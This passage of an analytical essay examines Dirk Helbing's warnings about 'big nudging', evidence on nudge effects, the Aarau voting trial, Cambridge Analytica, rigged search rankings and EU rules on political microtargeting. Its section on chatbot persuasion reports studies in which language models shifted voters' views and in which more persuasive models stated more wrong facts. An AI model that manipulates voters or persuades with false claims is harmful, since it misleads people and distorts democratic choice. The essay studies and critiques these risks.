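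Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They used the pattern of published results to estimate how many unfavorable ones were missing. After this correction, the average effect fell to about 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Some nudges may still work, because the average covers everything from automatic enrollment to food labels and could combine a few strong effects with many negligible ones.

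Two American nudge units gave Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos the records of all their trials, published or not. In 126 of these trials, nudges raised the desired behavior by 1.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, if 175 people in 1,000 would return a form without a nudge, about 189 would return it with one. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

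A commentator on the blog The Behavioral Scientist finds it hard to take nudging seriously after such results, which seems too harsh for a letter that costs almost nothing. The results also don't rule out Helbing's concern, since a shift of one voter in 200 could decide a close election. But returning a form is much easier than switching parties, so the 1.4-point figure is weak evidence about voting, which needs separate experiments.

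Some nudges are much stronger. In Behavioral Scientist's *Realistic Reasons to be Bullish on Nudging*, Ed Bradon of Britain's Behavioural Insights Team reports that the share of eligible 22- to 25-year-olds with a workplace pension rose from 20 to 88 percent after Britain introduced automatic enrollment. Employers also had to pay into these pensions, so the default may not explain the whole increase, but employer contributions alone are unlikely to explain it either.

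In *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) review the evidence and conclude that the same nudge can work well in one setting and fail or backfire in another, and that researchers cannot reliably predict which. Big nudging requires predicting how each individual will respond. A platform could partly get around this problem by trying many variants and keeping the ones that work, as the health ministry did in the walking campaign. This would require many users and quick feedback, but not a good theory of human behavior.

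Helbing's figure of 60 percent for irreproducible results in psychology is weak evidence about nudges in particular. WARC's *Now we can nudge better* points out that only a small share of the studies in the 2015 replication project came from behavioral economics. In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and replicated 11 of them, or about 60 percent.

### Do nudges distract from reform?

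The behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein raise a different objection, which does not depend on nudges being powerful. In a 2022 article they distinguished the "i-frame", in which problems come from individual weakness, from the "s-frame", in which they come from the rules and incentives people live under. They argue that their own field put too much effort into the i-frame, with modest results, and that this suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation. BP, for example, promoted the idea that people should calculate their personal carbon footprints. Chater and Loewenstein extended the argument in their 2026 book *It's on You*.

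Some experimental evidence supports the idea that nudges distract from stronger policies. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found in 2019 that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that made green electricity the default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that much of the lost support comes from overselling nudges.

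Bradon compares giving up on nudges to halting aspirin production because aspirin doesn't cure cancer. He does not think nudges can replace housing construction or a new energy system, but he argues that they are easier to get through a bureaucracy than big reforms, most of which stall or backfire. By his rough count, a single government could use 6,000 nudges, while the two American units ran 165 trials in four years. This is a good answer to the complaint that nudges are small, but not to Chater and Loewenstein, who would ask what politicians neglected while they worked on nudges.

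Their case is a better version of Helbing's complaint that the world's big problems have persisted despite nudging. But it fits poorly with his fear of remote-controlled citizens. If nudges are too weak to do much about climate change, personal profiles would have to make them much stronger before they could control a society.

### Helbing's alternative in Aarau

Helbing would rather have people make decisions together, and he took part in a trial of this in Aarau, a Swiss town of about 22,000 people. The town set aside 50,000 francs for ideas from residents and people living nearby. They proposed more than 100 ideas, then discussed and refined them in a series of meetings. After a feasibility check, 33 projects went to a vote. Each voter could spread points over several projects instead of ticking favorites.

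The most important change was in how votes were counted, as Evangelos Pournaras and others describe in a 2025 paper, *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*. Under the method of equal shares, each voter in effect controls an equal part of the budget, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it out of their parts. Suppose ten voters share 1,000 francs. Six want a festival for 900, five of those six also want a concert for 500, and the other four want a playground swing for 300. If the project with the most votes wins first, the festival leaves too little money for either of the others. Under equal shares, the festival's six supporters have only 600 francs and cannot pay for it, so the concert and the swing win instead.

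In Aarau this method funded 17 projects, where the usual method would have funded 7. It also spread the money more evenly across the town instead of sending most of it to the center. Helbing adds in Schweizer Monat that the vote mobilized more women, young people and older people. He calls the result "better than optimal" because it served several goals at once.

The comparison with 7 projects comes from counting the votes another way, so it isolates the effect of the counting rule quite well. But funding more projects is not necessarily better. With 50,000 francs, 17 projects can cost at most about 2,900 francs each on average, against about 7,100 for 7, so a town that needs one expensive thing may do worse under this rule. It is harder to tell what caused the gains in participation, because the ideas, meetings and publicity came together and there was no second town without them.

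The trial also could not show whether participation protects people from manipulation, since nobody tried to manipulate the voters and the 50,000 francs at stake gave little reason to try. The counting rule might offer some protection in principle, because someone who swayed 5 percent of the voters would control only roughly 5 percent of the money. In a close race between two candidates, the same 5 percent could decide the result. Researchers could test this by running a hidden campaign on volunteers who vote under both rules.

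What happened in Aarau is also hard to reconcile with the idea that crowds need independence. Residents met, heard each other's suggestions and changed their own, much like the students who improved by talking. Helbing's position makes more sense if he drops independence as the standard and objects only to influence that people can't see or respond to.

### What the 2026 handbook adds

Helbing has since edited a handbook on democracy and artificial intelligence with three colleagues. In the introduction, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*) restate Helbing's doubts about optimizing a society and warn that the wish to predict people encourages attempts to control them. In his own chapter, Pournaras returns to Aarau and argues that fair voting methods also reduce the effect of biases in AI systems that help people vote. This bears more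 directly on manipulation than the original trial did, but an accidental bias is easier to withstand than an opponent who looks for weak points.

In one chapter, Helbing and Sachit Mahajan say they want to repair basic democratic safeguards, such as transparency and checks and balances, to revive public deliberation and proportional representation, and to upgrade democracy with participatory budgets and new voting methods. Their tools include language models, so Helbing does not oppose AI in politics as such.

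In a chapter of his own, Helbing turns from big nudging to what he calls cybernetic societies, in which AI and "digital twins", detailed computer models of people or places, help to govern. He fears that societies will adopt such systems for safety and sustainability and then find them very hard to remove, so he wants an open debate first. Evidence that nudges have weak effects does less to undermine this argument about lock-in, because a system that allocates services or sets rules can restrict people's choices without persuading anyone.

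## Cambridge Analytica and political microtargeting

Cambridge Analytica was a data firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It sold political microtargeting, which uses personal data to send different messages to narrow groups or individuals. It specialized in psychographic profiling, which uses a model to infer people's personality traits from data such as their Facebook likes, so that a campaign can tailor its messages to those traits. In theory, this was very close to the "big nudging" Helbing had been warning about.

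### What Helbing and Zwitter said about the firm

The manifesto does not discuss Cambridge Analytica, although its English reading list includes Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus's article about the firm in the Swiss weekly *Das Magazin*. In an English text of the article that RIEAS reposted, the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, takes credit for an "integral part" in Trump's victory.

Andrej Zwitter, who co-wrote the manifesto, commented on Cambridge Analytica in April 2018, soon after the scandal over its Facebook data broke. He told Nguyen (2018), in the interview *The ethics of big data, Facebook & Cambridge Analytica*, that the firm had gone beyond profiling and used "Big Nudging". He objected to profiling people on sensitive matters such as politics without their consent. He also distinguished nudges that people know about from the use of unconscious desires to manipulate them.

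In *Facebook & Co* (The Globalist, 26 April 2018), Helbing described Facebook, Google and similar companies as "hirable platforms" for manipulating opinions and votes, without saying who had hired them. In his discussion paper *What's Wrong with AI?* (2019), he wrote that targeting had been used to manipulate elections, and cited a Guardian article about Cambridge Analytica in a footnote. He also wrote that big nudging had more or less replaced "one man one vote" with "one dollar one vote".

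In a February 2020 interview with the Wissenschaftskolleg, a research institute in Berlin, Helbing described how voters might be manipulated. Surveillance data would feed a "digital double" of each person, on which an operator could test what information would make that person vote for a certain party. Helbing said such doubles existed for basically everyone, but gave no evidence. In the 2019 paper, he had doubted that they would behave just like the people they imitate.

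He finally named Cambridge Analytica in his essay for Schweizer Monat, which dates from October 2023 or later because it cites a preprint from that month. The essay mentions the firm together with Team Jorge, an Israeli group that undercover journalists exposed in February 2023. Team Jorge sold hacking and armies of fake social media accounts, and boasted of having worked on 33 presidential elections. Fake accounts can deceive everyone in the same way, so using them is not necessarily microtargeting.

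### How the firm got its data and what it did with them

Richterich, in *How Data-driven Research Fuelled the Cambridge Analytica Controversy*, traces the data to "This Is Your Digital Life", a quiz app that the Cambridge University researcher Aleksandr Kogan developed in 2013. Roughly 300,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends as well, so Kogan's company obtained data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never heard of the quiz. The company passed data on to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent group.

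The legal consequences mostly concerned this data collection. Cambridge Analytica and SCL filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices and found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the people whose data it took.

*Online Political Microtargeting* (2018) reports that Cambridge Analytica's website claimed up to 5,000 data points on each of more than 230 million American voters. In an October 2020 letter to Parliament concluding her investigation, UK Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham said this claim was probably an exaggeration. Her staff found that the firm mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and employees privately doubted them. Denham also found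 no significant work by the firm for the Brexit campaign, apart from early inquiries involving the UK Independence Party.

The firm also does not seem to have used psychographics, its specialty, for Trump. In March 2017, the *New York Times* reported that company executives conceded they had never used it in his campaign. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still gives the more dramatic version, that the firm profiled 87 million people through Facebook and then advertised directly to all Facebook users in the United States. Zwitter's statement therefore describes fairly well what the firm was selling, but it is doubtful whether its customers got it.

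Jörg Pohle of Berlin's Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society told Nguyen that the outrage came from double standards. When Barack Obama's campaigns used social media data to target voters, he said, almost everyone cheered. An Austrian Parliament briefing on microtargeting dates the technique's first broad digital use in the United States to Obama's 2008 campaign. His 2012 campaign had an app that collected data about users' friends.

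Pohle is right that the friends had not agreed in either case. But Obama's supporters knew they were giving data to a campaign, and its app asked them to contact their friends themselves, while Kogan's users thought they were helping with research. Pohle's charge would embarrass anyone who noticed the problem only when Trump won, but not Helbing, who objects to the technique whoever benefits.

### The ballot, the purse and the free vote

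In Schweizer Monat, Helbing argues that microtargeting has shaken or even destroyed three pillars of democracy: the secret ballot, the freedom to vote as one wishes, and the principle of "one person, one vote". Browsing data reveal which party a person would choose, so the ballot is no longer secret. Manipulators can use this knowledge to make people vote against their own interests, "at least to some extent". Whoever spends more on such manipulation gets more votes, so votes are for sale.

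The claim about the secret ballot is the weakest. The secret ballot stops anyone from checking how a person voted, and profiling doesn't change that. Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that a model given the Facebook likes of one Democrat and one Republican could tell which was which about 85 percent of the time. But a landlord who pays a tenant to vote for his candidate still cannot check whether the tenant did, even if he can guess the tenant's opinions. In many American states, anyone can look up the party a voter registered with, and the ballot is still secret. Profiling threatens a different right, the privacy of political opinions, which matters a great deal to an employee whose boss dislikes her party.

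Helbing's worry about bought votes is shared by *Is political micro-targeting hijacking European democracy?*, published in Internet Policy Review in December 2017, which warned that commercial microtargeting could make it possible "to essentially buy elections". *The direct democracy paradox* (2025), a study of 40,000 political ads on Meta, the parent platform of Facebook and Instagram, offers some evidence from Switzerland. It found that Swiss voters were more likely to approve a referendum proposal when they had seen more advertising for it. This is only a correlation, and popular proposals may also attract more money. The ads reached 5.6 million voters 560 million times between 2021 and 2025, or about twice a month per voter.

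An experiment can separate the effect of spending from the popularity of a cause. During the 2020 US presidential election, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues studied an $8.9 million advertising program against Trump that involved two million persuadable voters in five contested states. A randomly chosen control group did not get the ads. After eight months, the ads had raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. The difference between the two effects was only just statistically significant.

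If all two million had seen the ads, those figures would mean a gain of roughly 7,000 votes in Biden's margin, at almost 1,300 dollars each. At that price, gaining 10,457 votes, his lead in Arizona, would have cost about 13 million dollars. A presidential campaign can afford that, but it would have needed to reach three million persuadable people in a state where 3.4 million voted. The calculation leaves out anyone who switched candidates, because the researchers could see only whether people had voted. Money can buy votes in this sense, but only in limited numbers, and posters and television have long given the rich a similar advantage.

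Helbing adds, again without citing a source, that such manipulation has happened in more than 60 countries. The number may come from reports in January 2020 that leaked documents showed Cambridge Analytica had worked in 68 countries, but a contract in a country doesn't show that the company changed anyone's vote there.

Trütsch (2019) went too far in the opposite direction, arguing that social media cannot manipulate public opinion in Switzerland because they were the main source of information for only 9 percent of the population and most voters relied on the official voting booklet. But 9 percent is far more than the margin in a close referendum, and people can be influenced by something that isn't their main source. The freedom of the vote depends on how strongly manipulation affects voters, which can't be determined from the number of countries or readers.

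### An election on a rigged search engine

The manifesto's evidence on this point is an experiment in India that Gerd Gigerenzer describes in his box. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published it in 2015. During India's 2014 parliamentary election, they recruited 2,150 undecided voters and asked whether they preferred Narendra Modi, Rahul Gandhi or Arvind Kejriwal. The voters then researched the candidates on a search engine the researchers had built. Everyone could open the same web pages, but each group's results listed pages favoring one candidate first. When asked again afterward, more participants supported the candidate their results favored. Very few had noticed anything wrong with the ranking.

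Gigerenzer overstates the effect when he reports an increase of 20 percentage points. Epstein and Robertson found shifts of 20 percent or more in their series of experiments, but they measured the relative growth in a candidate's support. If 100 of 300 undecided voters favor a candidate beforehand and 120 do so afterward, support has grown by 20 percent but only by about 7 percentage points. That is still large compared with the one voter in 200 who could decide a close election, but only undecided voters took part. They also gave their answers right after a single session, before any campaign, friend or newspaper could contradict the ranking.

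The researchers assigned the rankings at random, without using profiles, and everybody in a group saw the same order. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden ranking can sway voters, which supports the manifesto's warning about dominant search engines. It did not test whether knowing about each voter makes the manipulation stronger.

In 2017 Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues tested defenses against rigged rankings with 3,600 people from 39 countries. Without a warning, the ranking shifted preferences by 39 percent on the same relative scale. An alert that the results were biased cut this to 22 percent, and a more detailed alert cut it to 14 percent. Only alternating the results for the two candidates removed the effect. The findings give some support to both Helbing's demand for labels and his fear that labels would not be enough.

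### What personalization adds

A message can persuade people without being personalized, so to find out what the profile contributes, researchers have to compare a tailored message with another message. The result depends heavily on the comparison message they choose. Suppose half the voters are young and half are old, and a campaign has two ads. Ad A moves young voters by 6 points and old voters by 2, while ad B moves young voters by 2 and old voters by 4.

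| Strategy | Effect on the young | Effect on the old | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group gets the ad that suits it | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Everyone gets ad A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone gets ad B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Each group gets the wrong ad | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Targeting makes the campaign two and a half times as effective as sending people the wrong ads, but 25 percent more effective than sending everyone ad A. The second comparison is the one that matters in an election, because a campaign that can test its ads in advance would never send out the wrong ones.

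The best-known research on targeting ads by personality is a set of three field experiments on Facebook, which Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. The ads reached more than 3.5 million people. One experiment advertised cosmetics to women, with a lively ad for extraverts and a quiet one for introverts. The researchers inferred which women were extraverts or introverts from the pages they had liked. Women who saw the ad that matched their personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as those who saw the other ad. But the campaign led to only 390 purchases among the 3.1 million people it reached, or about one in 8,000.

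Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected that the experiment wasn't properly randomized. Facebook's software selects which members of a target group see an ad, and it may have shown the matching ads to women who were more likely to buy anyway. Buying cosmetics is also a smaller step than abandoning a political party.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues compared microtargeting with showing everyone the single best ad. They tested many American policy ads on a large sample, trained a model to predict which ad would work best on whom, and then let it choose ads for new participants. When all the ads concerned the same policy, microtargeting outperformed both the best single ad and a randomly chosen ad by 70 percent or more on average. However, the advantage appeared mainly on one of two policies. Using more than one characteristic of a person added no detectable benefit, so the gain hardly requires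 5,000 data points per person. Campaigns seem to know this. According to *The direct democracy paradox*, Swiss parties of the center and right mostly targeted older men, while those of the left mostly targeted young women.

Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from existing ads. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in 2024 with 8,587 people. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader's demographic and political data moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points, while its untargeted messages moved them by 6.2 points. The difference was not statistically significant, so tailoring had no detectable benefit.

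Francesco Salvi and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in 2025. They had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. In cases where GPT-4 with this information and a human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human, and having it did not make humans more persuasive. But the 64 percent figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with the information to humans without it, so it does not measure how much the information helped GPT-4.

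A much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, separates the two. Almost 77,000 British participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Personalization added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and a better prompt by up to 27 percent, mostly because the model then included more facts and figures in its answers. The more persuasive versions also got more of these facts wrong.

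These findings conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues gave the model a profile in a short, structured debate, while participants in the larger study could tell the model what they thought during the conversation. A chatbot can adapt to a voter without a profile by answering her objections, so a profile adds less. Targeting also adds little when people respond alike. In 2020, Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported that, across 59 experiments, American presidential campaign ads had small effects that varied little with the ad, the sender or the viewer.

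Given Helbing's concerns, recent findings on chatbot persuasion are in one way more worrying than Cambridge Analytica was. Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. If a model can do that with arguments alone, withholding personal data from it is a weak defense. However, open argument differs from nudging, which Helbing criticizes in his Scientific American box for tricking people when it ought to inform and persuade them. A chatbot does try to persuade, so the objection to it has to be that its facts are wrong or that it conceals whom it works for.

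*Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests that this concealment may matter more than the targeting. In its model, microtargeting makes voters worse off, but only their unawareness of who is behind a news item can change who wins the election.

### Data mailboxes, filters and European law

Helbing's remedy is to give people control over their data. In 2015 he and his co-authors proposed that companies be required to send a copy of whatever they collect about someone to that person's personal data store. In The Globalist he calls it a personal data mailbox, whose owner decides who may use which data, for what purpose, for how long and at what price. In Egon Zehnder's *The time has come to reinvent democracy and capitalism* (2019), he adds that AI assistants could learn which companies deserve trust. Companies would have to compete for trust,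 because one that misused data would soon lose access to most of its customers.

The mailbox would have hindered Kogan considerably, because he would have needed permission from each of the 87 million people, not just from the few hundred thousand who took his quiz. But those few hundred thousand might well have agreed, as they did in 2014, and a model trained on their data can still make guesses about others from easily obtained data, such as age and address. Helbing wants the assistant to set permissions in advance according to its owner's wishes, but it would need a very good profile of its owner to do so. Most people will also probably keep the default settings, which whoever programs the assistant would choose for everybody.

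European law has adopted part of the idea for political advertising. In *Wähler oder Verbraucher*, an article on the Facebook scandal, Heldt asked whether people may claim more protection as voters than as consumers. They can under the EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Advertisers may target political ads online only with data they collected directly from the person, and only if that person has separately consented to this use. Kogan's data on friends would not have qualified, because he did not collect it from them directly. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnic origin. Each ad must carry a label and state who paid for it and whether it was targeted.

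Google and Meta responded by withdrawing political advertising from the EU, citing legal uncertainty and the burden of compliance. This ends paid political microtargeting on their platforms there, at least officially, but also takes a cheap tool away from small parties. The label requirement won't make the operators of fake accounts like those Team Jorge sold disclose that they are advertising.

The EU's AI Act is not limited to advertising. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban covers only techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) counts the manipulation of citizens in elections among the risks that may be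 intolerable under this article. A violation would be hard to prove, because the harm from one altered vote is tiny and the experiments show how difficult it is to establish that a message altered any. AI systems meant to influence how people vote also fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules.

Neither law gives users the filters that Helbing and his co-authors wanted, which would let people choose and adjust the algorithms that rank their news and search results. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, because it requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. This protects people from rankings tailored to their weaknesses, but the rigged search engine in the Indian experiment would have met this requirement, because it showed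 everyone in a group the same list. Users would need to be able to switch to a ranking made by someone else to avoid that kind of manipulation.
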